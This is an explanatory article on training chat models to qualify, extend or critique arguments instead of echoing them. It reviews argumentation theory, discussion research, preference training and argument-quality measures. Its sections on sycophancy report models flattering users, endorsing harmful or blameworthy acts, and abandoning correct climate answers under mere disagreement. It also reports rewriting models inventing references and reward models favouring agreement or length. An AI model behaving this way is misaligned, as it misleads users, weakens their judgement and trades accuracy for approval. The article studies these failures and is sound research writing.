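# Training language models to qualify and extend arguments rather than echo them

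## What does it mean to add to an argument rather than echo it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer people. People bring chat models arguments as well as questions, such as a draft essay, a proposal at work, or an opinion about politics or ethics. The model can repeat the argument, praise it, qualify it, build on it or object to it. Researchers in education, machine learning and argumentation theory have all studied how replies that add something differ from those that don't, though they rarely use the same name for it.

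The *position text* is the text a model has to respond to, and it contains an argument. An *echo* restates or endorses that text without giving a new reason, limit, consequence or objection. A *qualification* states conditions under which the claim holds or fails. An *extension* adds a supporting reason, a case or a consequence, and a *critique* argues against something in the text. One reply may do several of these at once. The last three all act on some part of an argument, so we need to know what parts an argument has.

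### The parts of an argument

The usual analysis comes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* appeared in 1958. Formal logic divides an argument into premises and a conclusion. Toulmin thought this too coarse for the arguments people actually make, and distinguished six parts, which Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out with Toulmin's own example. Someone asserts that Harry is a British subject. That is the *claim*. Asked what she has to go on, she answers that Harry was born in Bermuda; these are the *grounds*, which Toulmin called data. Asked how she gets from the one to the other, she needs a general rule, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. This is the *warrant*, and the nationality statutes are its *backing*. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a *qualifier*,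 "presumably". Last comes the *rebuttal*, the circumstances in which the rule would not apply: both of Harry's parents were aliens, say, or he has become an American citizen. (In ordinary debate a rebuttal is a counter-argument. In Toulmin's scheme it is an exception.)

Toulmin insisted that Harry's birthplace and his parents' nationality are both relevant in different ways. The birthplace creates a presumption, and the fact that his parents were not aliens removes one way of defeating it. Extending and qualifying an argument differ in much the same way. An extension adds grounds, backing for the warrant, or a further claim that follows from the same grounds. A qualification adds a rebuttal and adjusts the qualifier to match. A critique denies the grounds or the warrant, or introduces something that outweighs them.

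Qualifiers are easy to misuse. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a dictionary entry from a French research laboratory, presents Toulmin's scheme as a dialogue with a challenger, in which "presumably" reflects the challenger's specific objections to the claim. On that reading, a speaker who says "probably" with no exception in mind changes only the tone of the claim.

The scheme shows which part of an argument a reply acts on, but not whether the reply is right. Toulmin also held that the standards for a good warrant vary by field, so a taxonomy may support one warrant, a statute another, and a table of statistics a third. An argument about public policy usually needs several kinds of support, including value judgements.

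### One argument and six replies

Take an invented position text of four sentences:

> The city should abolish bus fares. Fares keep poor residents from getting to work and to the doctor. Free buses would also reduce traffic by drawing drivers out of their cars. The city can cover the lost revenue by raising parking charges.

The opening sentence is the claim, and the others give grounds for it. The unstated warrant is roughly that a city should drop a charge that does this much harm if it can afford to. The text includes no qualifier or exceptions.

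A reader might echo an argument by replying, "You argue that the city should drop bus fares because they burden poor residents and keep people in their cars, and because parking charges could replace the income." This restatement may help the author check that her reader has understood her, but it doesn't change any part of her argument or give her a new reason for or against dropping fares.

*"This is a thoughtful and well-structured case that takes both fairness and practicality seriously."* Praise evaluates the argument without adding to it. The same sentence would fit a case for doubling the fares, so the author learns almost nothing about buses from it.

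*"This is a nuanced issue. Free buses have real benefits, but there are trade-offs too, and much will depend on local conditions."* This reply is the easiest of the six to mistake for a contribution because it sounds like a qualification, but it doesn't name any trade-off or condition. In Toulmin's terms, it adds a qualifier without a rebuttal, and an author who wanted to revise her text in response would not know which sentence to change.

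*"This works where the buses have room. On routes that are already full at rush hour, free travel would attract more passengers than the buses can carry, and some poor commuters would be left at the stop unless the city bought more buses first."* This is a real qualification because it limits the claim without rejecting it. It gives an exception that the author can check by counting passengers, and it restricts the claim to routes with spare seats or adds the condition that the city buy more buses first.

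*"There is another gain. If nobody has to pay at the front door, each stop takes less time, and the same fleet can run more trips."* The extension fully agrees with the author and adds a reason that doesn't depend on her original three, so it would still hold if her point about traffic turned out to be false.

*"The argument holds only if the fare is what stops poor residents from travelling. If the poorest districts have the fewest buses, a free ticket is of little use to people there, and the same money would help them more if it paid for new routes."* This critique challenges the premise of the fairness argument and uses the author's own concern for poor residents to argue against her conclusion. If the poorest districts turn out to be well served, the objection fails, but it still adds something to the discussion. Judging whether an addition is good requires people who can assess the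 reasoning. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of position texts and critiques rated by experts, is meant to provide those judgments.

### The same distinction in the study of discussion

Psychologists studying human conversation made much the same distinction in the 1970s. Marvin Berkowitz and John Gibbs wanted to know why some conversations about moral problems change how the speakers reason and others don't. *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development* (Berkowitz, 1980) describes how pairs of American undergraduates discussed moral dilemmas in five 45-minute sessions. The researchers interviewed each student before and after the sessions and scored the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning stages. They then looked for what distinguished the transcripts of pairs who had advanced.

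They settled on the *transact*, a move in which one speaker's reasoning operates on the other's. Their coding manual lists eighteen kinds. Representational transacts describe the partner's reasoning, by paraphrasing it or setting it beside one's own. Operational transacts analyse or reshape it. These include the extension, a further thought offered "in the spirit of your position"; the reasoning critique, one form of which the manual calls a "premise attack"; the competitive extension, which pushes the partner's reasoning to an extreme that neither speaker would accept; and the integration of both positions into a common view. In a few moves, such as "Why?", the speaker only asks for more reasoning.

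Under the manual's strict rules, a transact must concern the reasons for a choice, so merely stating one's verdict does not qualify. Neither does "I understand what you mean", which Berkowitz calls an unproven assertion; the speaker has to show the understanding by saying what was meant. In one exchange about mercy killing, a student offers a reason why an illegal act need not be wrong, and the partner agrees and calls it a nice way to put it. Berkowitz classes this as mere acquiescence. In another, a student says that stealing is not morally wrong if the thief feels it is the best thing to do. The partner finds the warrant and tests it by asking whether it would also excuse somebody who thought it best to climb a campus building and shoot everyone wearing a hat.

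The manual classifies moves as operational or representational and, separately, as competitive or non-competitive, so an operational move need not oppose the other person's argument. Extending and integrating, for example, are both operational and non-competitive.

The early evidence for the scheme was suggestive but thin. Berkowitz and Gibbs scored eight dialogues from two pairs, one that had advanced and one that had not, without knowing which pair was which. Transacts made up 32% of the first pair's talk and 6% of the second's. Scores also distinguished the two groups in further small tests, on ten pairs and then on six. However, the scorers had devised the scheme themselves, and the pairs had not been assigned to different ways of talking, so abler students may simply have been more likely both to use transacts and to advance. Two scorers agreed 93% of the time on whether a clearly scorable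 statement was a transact, but only 53% of the time on which kind it was. Berkowitz also reports, as a preliminary finding, that descriptive transacts did not predict development well. Conventional training for peer counsellors increased only descriptive transacts.

Kruger (1992), in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, came closer to a controlled test. She randomly assigned 48 girls, averaging eight and a half years old, to discuss two dilemmas about fairness with either a friend or their mother. The girls who talked with a friend used more active transacts, meaning unprompted ones, and reasoned better afterwards. Random assignment makes the finding that the type of partner mattered fairly secure. The evidence that the transacts caused the better reasoning is correlational, though the correlation held with both kinds of partner. Both studies also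 measured how discussion affected the participants, whose reasoning may improve without the discussion producing a better argument about the dilemma.

The same coding works in ordinary classrooms. In *Applying Social Cognitive Domain Theory for Moral Education*, Powers codes a lesson on whether the Boston Tea Party justified destroying property. A pupil argues that property, unlike a person, can be repaired. The teacher calls this a very good answer and restates it, which Powers codes as instruction and paraphrase. A classmate then asks whether it would be all right for protesters to destroy a rich person's house, which counts as a competitive extension. The pupil responds by refining her argument to distinguish a home from a workplace.

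Later researchers who wanted to automate the coding often required only that the speaker show some reasoning and refer to an idea from earlier in the conversation. In *Taking Transactivity Detection to a New Level*, Fiacco, Haan and colleagues found that nearly 80% of posts by master's students on a leadership course passed this test, so it no longer separated good contributors from weak ones. A fluent chat model would presumably pass it nearly every time. The researchers replaced the test with separate ratings for active listening, extending ideas and challenging views. One of their example replies begins "I agree that re-training employees will typically be worthwhile" and then asks whether every employee should get it. They count this as a mild challenge because the writer accepts the view but qualifies one aspect of it. The challenge rating measures only how clearly and strongly a reply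 opposes a view, while the extension rating covers the soundness of its reasoning. Two raters agreed least on extension, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.69, against 0.77 for challenge and 0.80 for listening.

Research on teaching has a related concept, *uptake*, which *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (2021) defines as building on what the other person has said. It includes acknowledgement and repetition as well as elaboration. If a pupil says that she added 30 to 70, a teacher who answers "Okay, you added 30 to 70" has shown uptake, and so has one who asks where the 70 came from. Repetition captured a good part of uptake, but a broader automatic measure that also picked up reformulations and answers to questions did better, and it correlated with teaching quality in three datasets. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner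 Reasoning* (2026) applies an uptake measure to transcripts of tutoring sessions. Because a perfect echo can score well on such a measure, a high score shows that a reply attends to what came before, but not that it adds anything.

### Reasonable parrots

In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, argumentation researchers Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) propose building the distinction into chat models. The title refers to "stochastic parrots", a well-known description of language models as systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. A *reasonable* parrot would express doubts, rebut arguments and offer alternatives, and would let the user decide rather than try to persuade her. The proposal's three principles are relevance (arguments should fit the context), responsibility (claims should be backed by evidence) and freedom (replies should keep the discussion open).

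In their example, a child asks ChatGPT how to convince her parents that she needs a new smartphone. The model suggested showing that she needed it, stressing the practical benefits and picking the right moment. Its answer included no counter-arguments and no questions about her age or why she wanted the phone. When asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone, the same model gave an answer that took into account age, maturity and the family's finances. The first answer did more than echo the child, since it gave her plenty that was new to her, but all of it supported what she already wanted.

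As a remedy, Musi and colleagues prompted existing models to produce a conversation among four parrots. The Socratic parrot questions starting points, the Cynical one rebuts, the Aristotelian one points out fallacies and the Eclectic one offers other perspectives. When the child says that all her friends have new phones, the parrots ask whether fitting in is her best argument and whether a newer phone would help with her schoolwork. The paper argues for a position and illustrates it with a few short dialogues, but it does not test whether users reason better afterwards. The roles are also unbalanced, since three of the four parrots challenge somebody and none has the job of agreeing with a correct point and supplying a better reason for it.

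### How a chat model is made

Whether a model behaves like any of these parrots depends heavily on its training, which has two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first, *pre-training*, in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not yet learned to serve a particular purpose. The second stage, *post-training*, prepares it for use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays out the standard method. Developers first train the base model on examples of good answers. The model then writes several replies to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies by predicting which ones people would favour. In the next step, *reinforcement learning*,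 the chat model writes replies and developers adjust it to earn higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. They repeat the cycle many times with fresh data. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. No such check exists for a reply to the case for free buses, so the reward has to come from a person's preference or from that of a *judge model*, a language model that rates texts in place of people. A comparison between two replies records which one the reader preferred, but not whether she preferred it because it added something.

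### Repeating, agreeing and giving way

People who complain that chat models are "yes-men" conflate three behaviours: repeating the content of the position text, agreeing with its verdict, and changing an answer because the user wants it changed. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a careful critic often repeats an argument before attacking it, while the reply "Yes, abolish the fares" agrees but repeats almost nothing. Saying "I disagree" without giving a reason adds as little to an argument as praise does. A reply can agree with everything in an argument and still add to it, as the extension above did by pointing out faster boarding.

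Giving way is a form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, whatever the merits. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the term only if the user gives a cue, the model's answer moves towards it, and the answer gets worse as a result. Agreement alone meets none of these conditions, so experimenters need a comparison. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), they usually give the model a structured task, apply pressure by stating an opposing belief or disputing its first answer, and see whether the answer changes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes this substantive sycophancy from social sycophancy, such as excessive praise or validation, which can occur without any change in the model's judgement.

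Praise is also distinct from agreement. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can flatter a user while disagreeing, or agree without praising. They count praise as excessive only when it is more than the contribution's quality and the speaker's ability warrant. For example, warm congratulations on a simple sum are more appropriate for a five-year-old than for an engineer.

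There is some evidence that honest and sycophantic agreement differ inside the models themselves. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used sums and simple facts that a model answered correctly when nobody had stated a view. They called agreement with a correct claim genuine and agreement with a false one sycophantic. For each behaviour, they took the model's average internal activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not, which gave a direction in the space of activations. In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 would mean identical), but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to the activations made the model accept more false claims, but left its acceptance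 of true claims and its praise largely unchanged.

That is encouraging for anyone hoping to train out one without the other, but the experiment needed an answer key, and the argument about buses has none. The reason a user gives can stand in for the key. Suppose a model has objected that the poorest districts have few buses. If the user replies only that she still thinks the objection is wrong, and the model withdraws it, the model has given in to pressure. If she produces a timetable showing that those districts have the most frequent service in the city, the model should withdraw the objection.

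## Do language models echo, and what in their training pushes them to?

Most research on whether language models repeat, agree with or give way to people concerns agreement, usually with people who describe a quarrel or a personal decision. Much less of it examines how models respond to someone's argument.

### Repeating the content

Some of the closest evidence on repetition comes from rewriting, a task related to replying. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve argumentative texts. The texts were student essays, some in three successive drafts, and very short arguments in English and German. Huber and Niklaus tried six models, dropped two whose output was barely legible, and compared originals with rewrites on 57 automatic measures. One procedure matched the sentences of each rewrite with those of the original to show whether the model had copied, merged,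 deleted or added sentences.

The strongest model, a version of Llama 3.1, mostly merged sentences. On the longer texts, it did this three to eight times per text on average and added fewer than one wholly new sentence for every two texts. It used longer words and kept the original paragraphs, often giving each one a headline. The models generally shortened the texts, except for the very short arguments, which grew by about 40%.

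Huber and Niklaus also read ten of Llama's rewrites from each dataset. One student claimed that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs, but didn't explain this properly in any draft. A good editor would ask for an explanation or cut the point, but the model did neither. When an author had cited references, the model sometimes made up more.

On a separate sample, two reviewers who did not know which text was the rewrite preferred it 79% of the time, though they agreed on only about two thirds of the texts. This matters for training because developers build reward models from comparisons like these. Reviewers can prefer a rewrite for its wording alone, even when its weakest claim is unchanged.

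These models had modest abilities even by 2025 standards, and a request to "improve" a text invites copy-editing. Counting new sentences also misses any new reason added to an existing sentence. A current model might well mention the stairs immediately if asked what is wrong with the essay.

### Agreeing with the user

There is much more evidence on agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, gave 11 models 11,587 prompts. Of these, 3,027 were ordinary requests for advice, with human answers from Reddit or professional columnists. Another 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong; the researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The remaining 6,560 were statements about potentially harmful acts, such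 as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. For each set, the researchers measured how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

In one of the forum posts, the author had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. A human replied that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answered that the author was not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable". It also repeated the author's own excuse, saying it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

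The models sided with the author in 51% of the forum cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a clear position. The human figure for the forum is zero because the researchers selected only posts that the community had condemned. An individual reader would surely have excused some of them, so the ordinary requests for advice are a fairer comparison.

Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and journalists have read such figures both as relative increases and as percentage points. The Korea Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's V3 affirmed users' actions 55 percent more than humans did, while The Decoder gave the gaps in percentage points above a human rate of 39%. Percentage points are correct, according to the counts in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. On requests for advice, people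 endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of the answers that took a side, and DeepSeek's model did so in 94.3%, which is 55 points more. The eleven models average about 87%, which is some 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. Taken literally, "49% more often" would mean a rate of about 58%, which understates the gap.

Those percentages leave out every reply that took no explicit side, which was between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to requests for advice and 68% of the human answers. The researchers excluded these replies because two annotators agreed only 49% of the time when sorting replies into explicit endorsement, implicit endorsement, neutrality and disapproval, but 84% of the time when separating only explicit endorsement from disapproval. Still, the exclusion makes the contrast look starker than a user would find it. Of all GPT-5's replies, about 39% explicitly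 endorsed the user's action, against 12% of all the human answers. Nine of the eleven models exceeded the human rate on this measure too.

Cheng and colleagues measured a bias towards saying yes. That differs from the share of replies that echo, because a reply can endorse a plan and still add a good reason for it.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

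On a seven-point scale, people who received validation rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined dilemmas and by 1.04 points in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Neither the reply's tone (warm or mechanical) nor whether participants believed a human had written it made a significant difference to these judgements.

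People nevertheless rated the validating replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. But the alternative in the live chats was a chatbot instructed to find the user in the wrong. That is *contrarianism*, a tendency to object whatever the merits, and it is not surprising that people preferred automatic agreement to it. The experiments cannot show how people would rate a reply that accepted part of their account and limited the rest.

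An exploratory analysis of the live chats bears more directly on whether the chatbots added anything to what users told them. The validating chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten replies, so its users mostly heard their own side of the story. The disapproving chatbot raised it much more often.

### Giving way under pressure

Models' tendency to give way is easier to study on questions with known answers. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a test of 15 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged the models' correct answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of climate change. When a model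 dropped a correct answer, simple disagreement was enough about eight times in ten.

The eight-in-ten figure covers only the correct answers that models abandoned. It shows which kind of pressure caused most of those reversals, not how often models abandon correct answers. A model that accepts a fabricated study may be responding to what looks like a reason, and it may be unable to check the study during the conversation, whereas a user who only says that she disagrees has given it no reason to change its answer.

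In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) notes that UNESCO published no results by model for this experiment. Illingworth ran a small version on three public chatbots. In 27 conversations about three false climate claims, none of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five Illingworth had claimed to be a climate scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to rank the products. The chatbots' firmness at the first objection fits poorly with UNESCO's pattern, perhaps because the models were newer or the claims too well known.

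A user can also apply pressure without objecting. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models agree more when the user seems more committed to a position. Most position texts are written with conviction, so if the user presents one as her own view, its tone may already push the model towards agreement.

Models may sometimes agree simply because they cannot tell whether an argument is good. In the UNESCO study, the best models answered 88 to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, but the top scores fell to 71 to 77% when models had to judge whether a finding counted for or against a claim. A model that resisted all social pressure would still need that skill to criticise an argument well.

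### Sycophancy in everyday use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real conversations. The company sampled a million chats from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

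The rate of sycophancy was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in the rest. Anthropic suggests that this helps explain the result for relationships, because users pushed back in 21% of those conversations and 15% of the others. But at the reported rates, six extra percentage points of pushback would raise the share of sycophantic conversations by only about half a percentage point. The company's other suggestion, that Claude gets only one side of the story, seems more promising. A model can hardly represent an absent partner's reasons if nobody has supplied them, although it can point out that they are missing.

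Anthropic's 9% is far below the 79% in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, and much of the gap comes from what each figure counts. The 79% is the share of actions that an earlier Claude model endorsed, counting only those on which it took a side. That model explicitly endorsed the user in about 18% of all its replies to requests for advice. Some of those users presumably deserved the endorsement, whereas Anthropic's judge was looking for excess. Anthropic also combines praise, agreement and giving way in one score, so the 9% doesn't show which is most common.

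Anthropic reports progress in the models it introduced that spring. When giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as its predecessor, and Claude Mythos Preview also improved. The company made the test harder by having both models continue real conversations in which older models had already been sycophantic. It had trained both on invented relationship conversations but cannot say how much of the improvement came from that, and the judge was again one of its own models. By contrast, the Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but they flatter more and more"), describes a wider Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse,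 including the tendency to agree with the user.

### How training on preferences rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced the tendency to echo to how developers train chat models. They tested five models of the time. In one task, they asked for comments on an argument and varied only what the user said about it. The models gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the argument and more negative feedback when she claimed to dislike it.

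Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the comparisons that developers use to build reward models. They analysed about 15,000 pairs of replies in which a person had chosen the better one, and used a language model to label how the two replies differed. Other things being equal, a reply was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's views. Raters also favoured truthful replies, but they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one, as people easily do when they cannot check the facts or already believe the error.

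A reward model has only these choices to learn from. In the usual method, it gives each reply a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Suppose one of two otherwise equally good replies agrees with the user, and raters choose it 60% of the time (an invented figure). To fit these choices, the reward model must score the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

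During reinforcement learning, agreeing can then earn the chat model a higher score, and the main restraint is the penalty for drift. If β is the weight of that penalty and training reaches its optimum, the odds that the model agrees equal its earlier odds multiplied by e^(0.41/β). With β at 1, a model that used to agree half the time ends up agreeing 60% of the time, as often as raters favour agreement. With β at 0.1, it agrees 98% of the time, far more often than raters favour agreement.

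Real training seldom reaches that optimum, and real replies differ in many other ways, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The same calculation applies to anything else that raters mildly favour, including the smooth wording that Huber and Niklaus's reviewers liked.

When Sharma and colleagues selected replies, or trained a model, for high scores from a reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased as predicted and others did not. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training contribute too. Preference training is therefore one of several causes, though it is the one developers control most directly.

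In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot applauding foolish or dangerous plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests before release looked specifically for sycophancy.

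Withdrawing the faulty update removed an extreme case but left the ordinary tendency in place. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before that update. When it took a side on an action described in a request for advice, it endorsed the action 91% of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after the withdrawal, had the same endorsement rate.

### What user approval can teach

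A thumbs-up or a choice between two replies doesn't record why someone liked one. Collecting more of these ratings would only make the reward model better at predicting users' approval. To reward replies that add to an argument, a developer needs raters who judge what each reply adds and who know the subject well enough to notice when it adds nothing.

Developers could instead reward engagement, meaning how much people use a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement and that companies therefore have little incentive to reduce it, but their participants only said whether they would come back. In a study of 438 people, Hall and Hart (2026) found that participants preferred a chatbot that validated them but engaged more with one that challenged them. If that result holds more widely, the commercial case for flattery is weaker than Cheng and colleagues suppose,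 and a model trained on ratings would turn out differently from one trained on use. Engagement would still be a poor measure of how much a chatbot contributes, because a person may keep talking to it either because it made her think or because it annoyed her and she wants to win the argument.

It is also uncertain how far findings about personal advice apply to arguments. Someone who asks whether she was wrong to leave her sister off a guest list has more at stake than someone who pastes in a stranger's column about bus fares. Someone who shares her own draft is in between, since she may hope for praise but still want to find mistakes before her readers do. Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing this last case when they asked models to comment on arguments, and the models' feedback did follow the user's stated likes and dislikes. But the researchers scored only how positive the feedback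 was. A higher score could mean that a model made the same objection more kindly, or that it dropped the objection and deprived the author of useful criticism.

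## What do the standard measures of argument quality capture?

Computer scientists were scoring arguments well before chat models became popular. A developer who wants to reward replies that add something could start from their measures, which come with definitions, rated examples and published results.

### Fifteen dimensions

By 2017 researchers had developed many of these measures with little planning. Some scored how well students organised their essays, while others studied which forum posts changed readers' minds or which side won a formal debate. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys this work and the theory behind it, from Aristotle onwards, and proposes a single taxonomy with three branches. *Cogency*, or logical quality, is whether the reasons support the conclusion. *Effectiveness*, or rhetorical quality,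 is whether the argument persuades its audience. *Reasonableness*, or dialectical quality, is whether the argument helps people who disagree to resolve the issue. The three branches, their eleven narrower dimensions and a score for overall quality make fifteen dimensions in total.

| Branch | Dimension | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | The premises are worth believing. |
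| | Local relevance | The premises count for or against the conclusion. |
| | Local sufficiency | Together, the premises make it rational to draw the conclusion. |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | The author comes across as worth believing. |
| | Emotional appeal | The emotions it creates make the audience more open to the argument. |
| | Clarity | The language is correct and unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression. |
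| | Appropriateness | The style suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion. |
| | Arrangement | The issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order. |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts both the choice of arguments and the way the author puts them. |
| | Global relevance | The argument helps people reach a conclusion on the issue. |
| | Global sufficiency | The argument adequately rebuts the objections that one can anticipate. |

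The local dimensions concern an argument's internal quality, and the global ones concern its place in a debate. The position text about bus fares does fairly well on local relevance, since all its reasons bear on whether to abolish fares. It does badly on global sufficiency because it answers no objections, not even the obvious one that free buses could become overcrowded. Possible objections are endless, so Wachsmuth and colleagues follow the philosopher T. Edward Damer in counting only those that the author could have foreseen.

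Global relevance and global sufficiency come closest to measuring whether a reply adds anything. An echo should fail on global relevance, because repeating what everyone in a debate has already heard does not help to settle it. Global sufficiency depends on how well a text answers objections, including those that a qualification or critique would raise, so an author who answers a good objection in her next draft should score higher. This measure suits her text better than the reply, however. A reader who points out that the rush-hour buses are full would score poorly, because he has raised an objection without rebutting any.

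To try out the taxonomy, three of the researchers scored 320 posts from debate websites on every dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The posts covered 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, and all three raters considered 304 posts to be arguments. On global sufficiency, the majority score was 1 for 231 posts, 2 for 72 and 3 for one. The post that scored 3 opposed the bottle ban and addressed the obvious objection about pollution by mentioning new compostable bottles.

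The raters often disagreed. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, even the two who agreed most reached only 0.51 on overall quality, 0.42 on global relevance and 0.27 on global sufficiency. The raters also found it hard to score the branches separately. Cogency scores correlated at 0.81 with effectiveness and at 0.71 with global relevance, so a post with strong reasons also tended to score high for helping the debate.

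Length may explain part of this. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained a simple program on the posts about 15 of the 16 issues and had it predict the experts' average scores for posts about the remaining one, repeating this for each issue. For global relevance, always guessing the average gave an error of 0.43 points. The program's error was 0.37, both when it used eight kinds of information about each text, including vocabulary, spelling and sentiment, and when it used length alone. For global sufficiency, the error was 0.26 for guessing the average and 0.22 for both versions of the program.

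The full program also came slightly closer to the experts' majority verdict on these two dimensions than two of the three experts did, even though each expert's vote counted towards that majority. Longer arguments may really be better, since answering an objection takes words. But a developer who used such scores as a reward could easily end up with a model that simply wrote more.

### Ratings and comparisons

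Wachsmuth and colleagues used absolute ratings, in which a rater gives each argument a number. One rater's 2 may be another's 3, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. Many researchers therefore use pairwise comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two arguments. People find this easier and are more consistent at it, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of arguments.

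IBM's researchers collected both kinds of judgement from crowd workers. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) describes their dataset, IBMRank, which has individual ratings for 5,298 arguments, and shows that these ratings are consistent with comparisons between pairs. The researchers limited the length of arguments to discourage raters from rewarding it. Wachsmuth and Werner give the limit as 36 words and object that it rules out deeper reasoning. The bus-fare text, at 42 words, would have been too long even without a rebuttal.

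The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It gives each argument *i* a score *s*_i and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*_i) / (exp(*s*_i) + exp(*s*_j)).

This is the formula that reward models use to learn from people's choices, written slightly differently. Suppose raters prefer argument A to argument B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B to C in 12 of 20. To fit these results, A must score ln(15/5), or 1.10, more than B, and B must score ln(12/8), or 0.41, more than C. Only differences matter, so C can score 0, which puts B at 0.41 and A at about 1.50. The probability that A beats C is then exp(1.50) / (exp(1.50) + 1), or about 82%, although nobody has compared the two. Researchers can rank a large collection by comparing only a fraction of the possible pairs.

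Only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so a score has no meaning outside the set of arguments that produced it. If a model writes ten echoes of the bus-fare text and raters compare them with one another, the smoothest will probably rank first, even though a rater using an absolute scale could give all ten the lowest mark.

### Models as raters

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested whether language models could make the comparisons in place of people. The study used 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from a debate website. For each pair, a crowd worker had already said which argument was better logically, rhetorically and dialectically. Twelve models with freely downloadable parameters answered the same questions with "A", "B" or "Tie". Ocampo and colleagues ran each model three times, took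 the majority answer and computed Bradley-Terry scores from the results.

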